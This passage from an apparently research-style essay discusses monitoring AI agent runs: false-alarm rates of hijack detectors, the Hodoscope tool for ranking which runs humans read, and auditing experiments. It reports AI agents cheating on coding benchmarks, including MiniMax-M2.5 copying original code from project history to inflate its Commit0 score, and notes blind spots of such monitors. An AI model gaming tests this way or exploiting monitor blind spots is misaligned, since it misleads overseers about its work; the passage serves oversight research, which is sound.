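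It would also need a great many harmless runs. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised no false alarms in 825 harmless runs, but this shows only that its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.4%, which could still mean about 4,000 false alarms in a million runs. On a second benchmark, the same detector did about as well as guessing, because it had learned the wording of the first benchmark instead of how hijacked agents behave. Goals that researchers plant may likewise carry traces of how they were planted, so a detector that finds them could still miss goals that arise by accident.

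### Choosing which runs to read first

An alarm that is right 0.4% of the time is useless for shutting agents down, but it may still help people decide which runs to read. In the invented example, 1,000 randomly chosen runs would contain 0.1 bad runs on average, while 1,000 flagged runs would contain about 4. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends setting a detector's threshold by how many alerts a team can handle.

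The best evidence for this use comes from Hodoscope, Zhong and colleagues' tool for comparing groups of runs, such as those of different models on the same tasks. A language model summarises what each action does and why, leaving out details of the particular task. The tool converts the summaries into embeddings and places them on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions are close together. It then looks for places where one group's actions are unusually concentrated. For group $g$ at point $p$, it calculates

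$$\Delta_g(p) = f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} f_{g'}(p)$$

where $f_g(p)$ is the density of that group's actions around the point and $K$ is the number of groups. If the density is 6 for one group and 1 and 3 for two others, the difference is 4. The tool recommends actions with a large difference first, while also spreading its choices across the map.

Zhong and colleagues tried this on three sets of programming runs that contained known cheating. The table gives the average position of the first clear case of cheating in each reading order:

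| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group differences and distance | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Distance alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Choosing actions only for their distance from those already chosen did worse on average than choosing at random. This is a reason to be cautious about sending people the strangest runs first, although a novelty score is slightly different because it measures distance from past behaviour. Favouring areas where a group's own actions were dense, without comparing groups, did about as well as the full tool on Commit0 and SWE-bench. On ImpossibleBench, this method reached the first clear case only at position 62 on average, so comparing groups made a large difference there.

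The researchers found previously unknown cheating on Commit0 with the tool. MiniMax-M2.5 had been copying the original code from the project's history, and its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% after the benchmark's maintainers removed the history. As in several earlier cases, this may be a new way to get a high score more than a new goal.

The method works less well if all the groups misbehave equally often, so it could miss an unwanted goal shared by every version of an agent unless the designers also compared different tasks or settings. It can also miss something that happens in only one run.

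Evidence for sorting transcripts by strangeness is mixed. The auditor in Treutlein and colleagues' game found many incriminating examples by reading transcripts that the AI agent had scored highly for "Unprompted Bizarre Behavior". In AuditBench, the investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when it could read 50 transcripts chosen for how concerning and bizarre they were. It found one behaviour, deferring to users who were wrong, much more often, but it also spent less time questioning the models and followed false leads from the transcripts. The test conversations mostly concerned serious sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involved, so this was a hard test for the method.

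Designers who sort runs should also read a random sample of the unflagged ones, since otherwise they cannot estimate what the sorting misses. This takes a lot of reading, because even if they read 1,000 unflagged runs and found nothing wrong, the true rate of bad runs could be as high as about 0.3%, or roughly 2,900 of the 980,000 runs that the alarm in the example did not flag.
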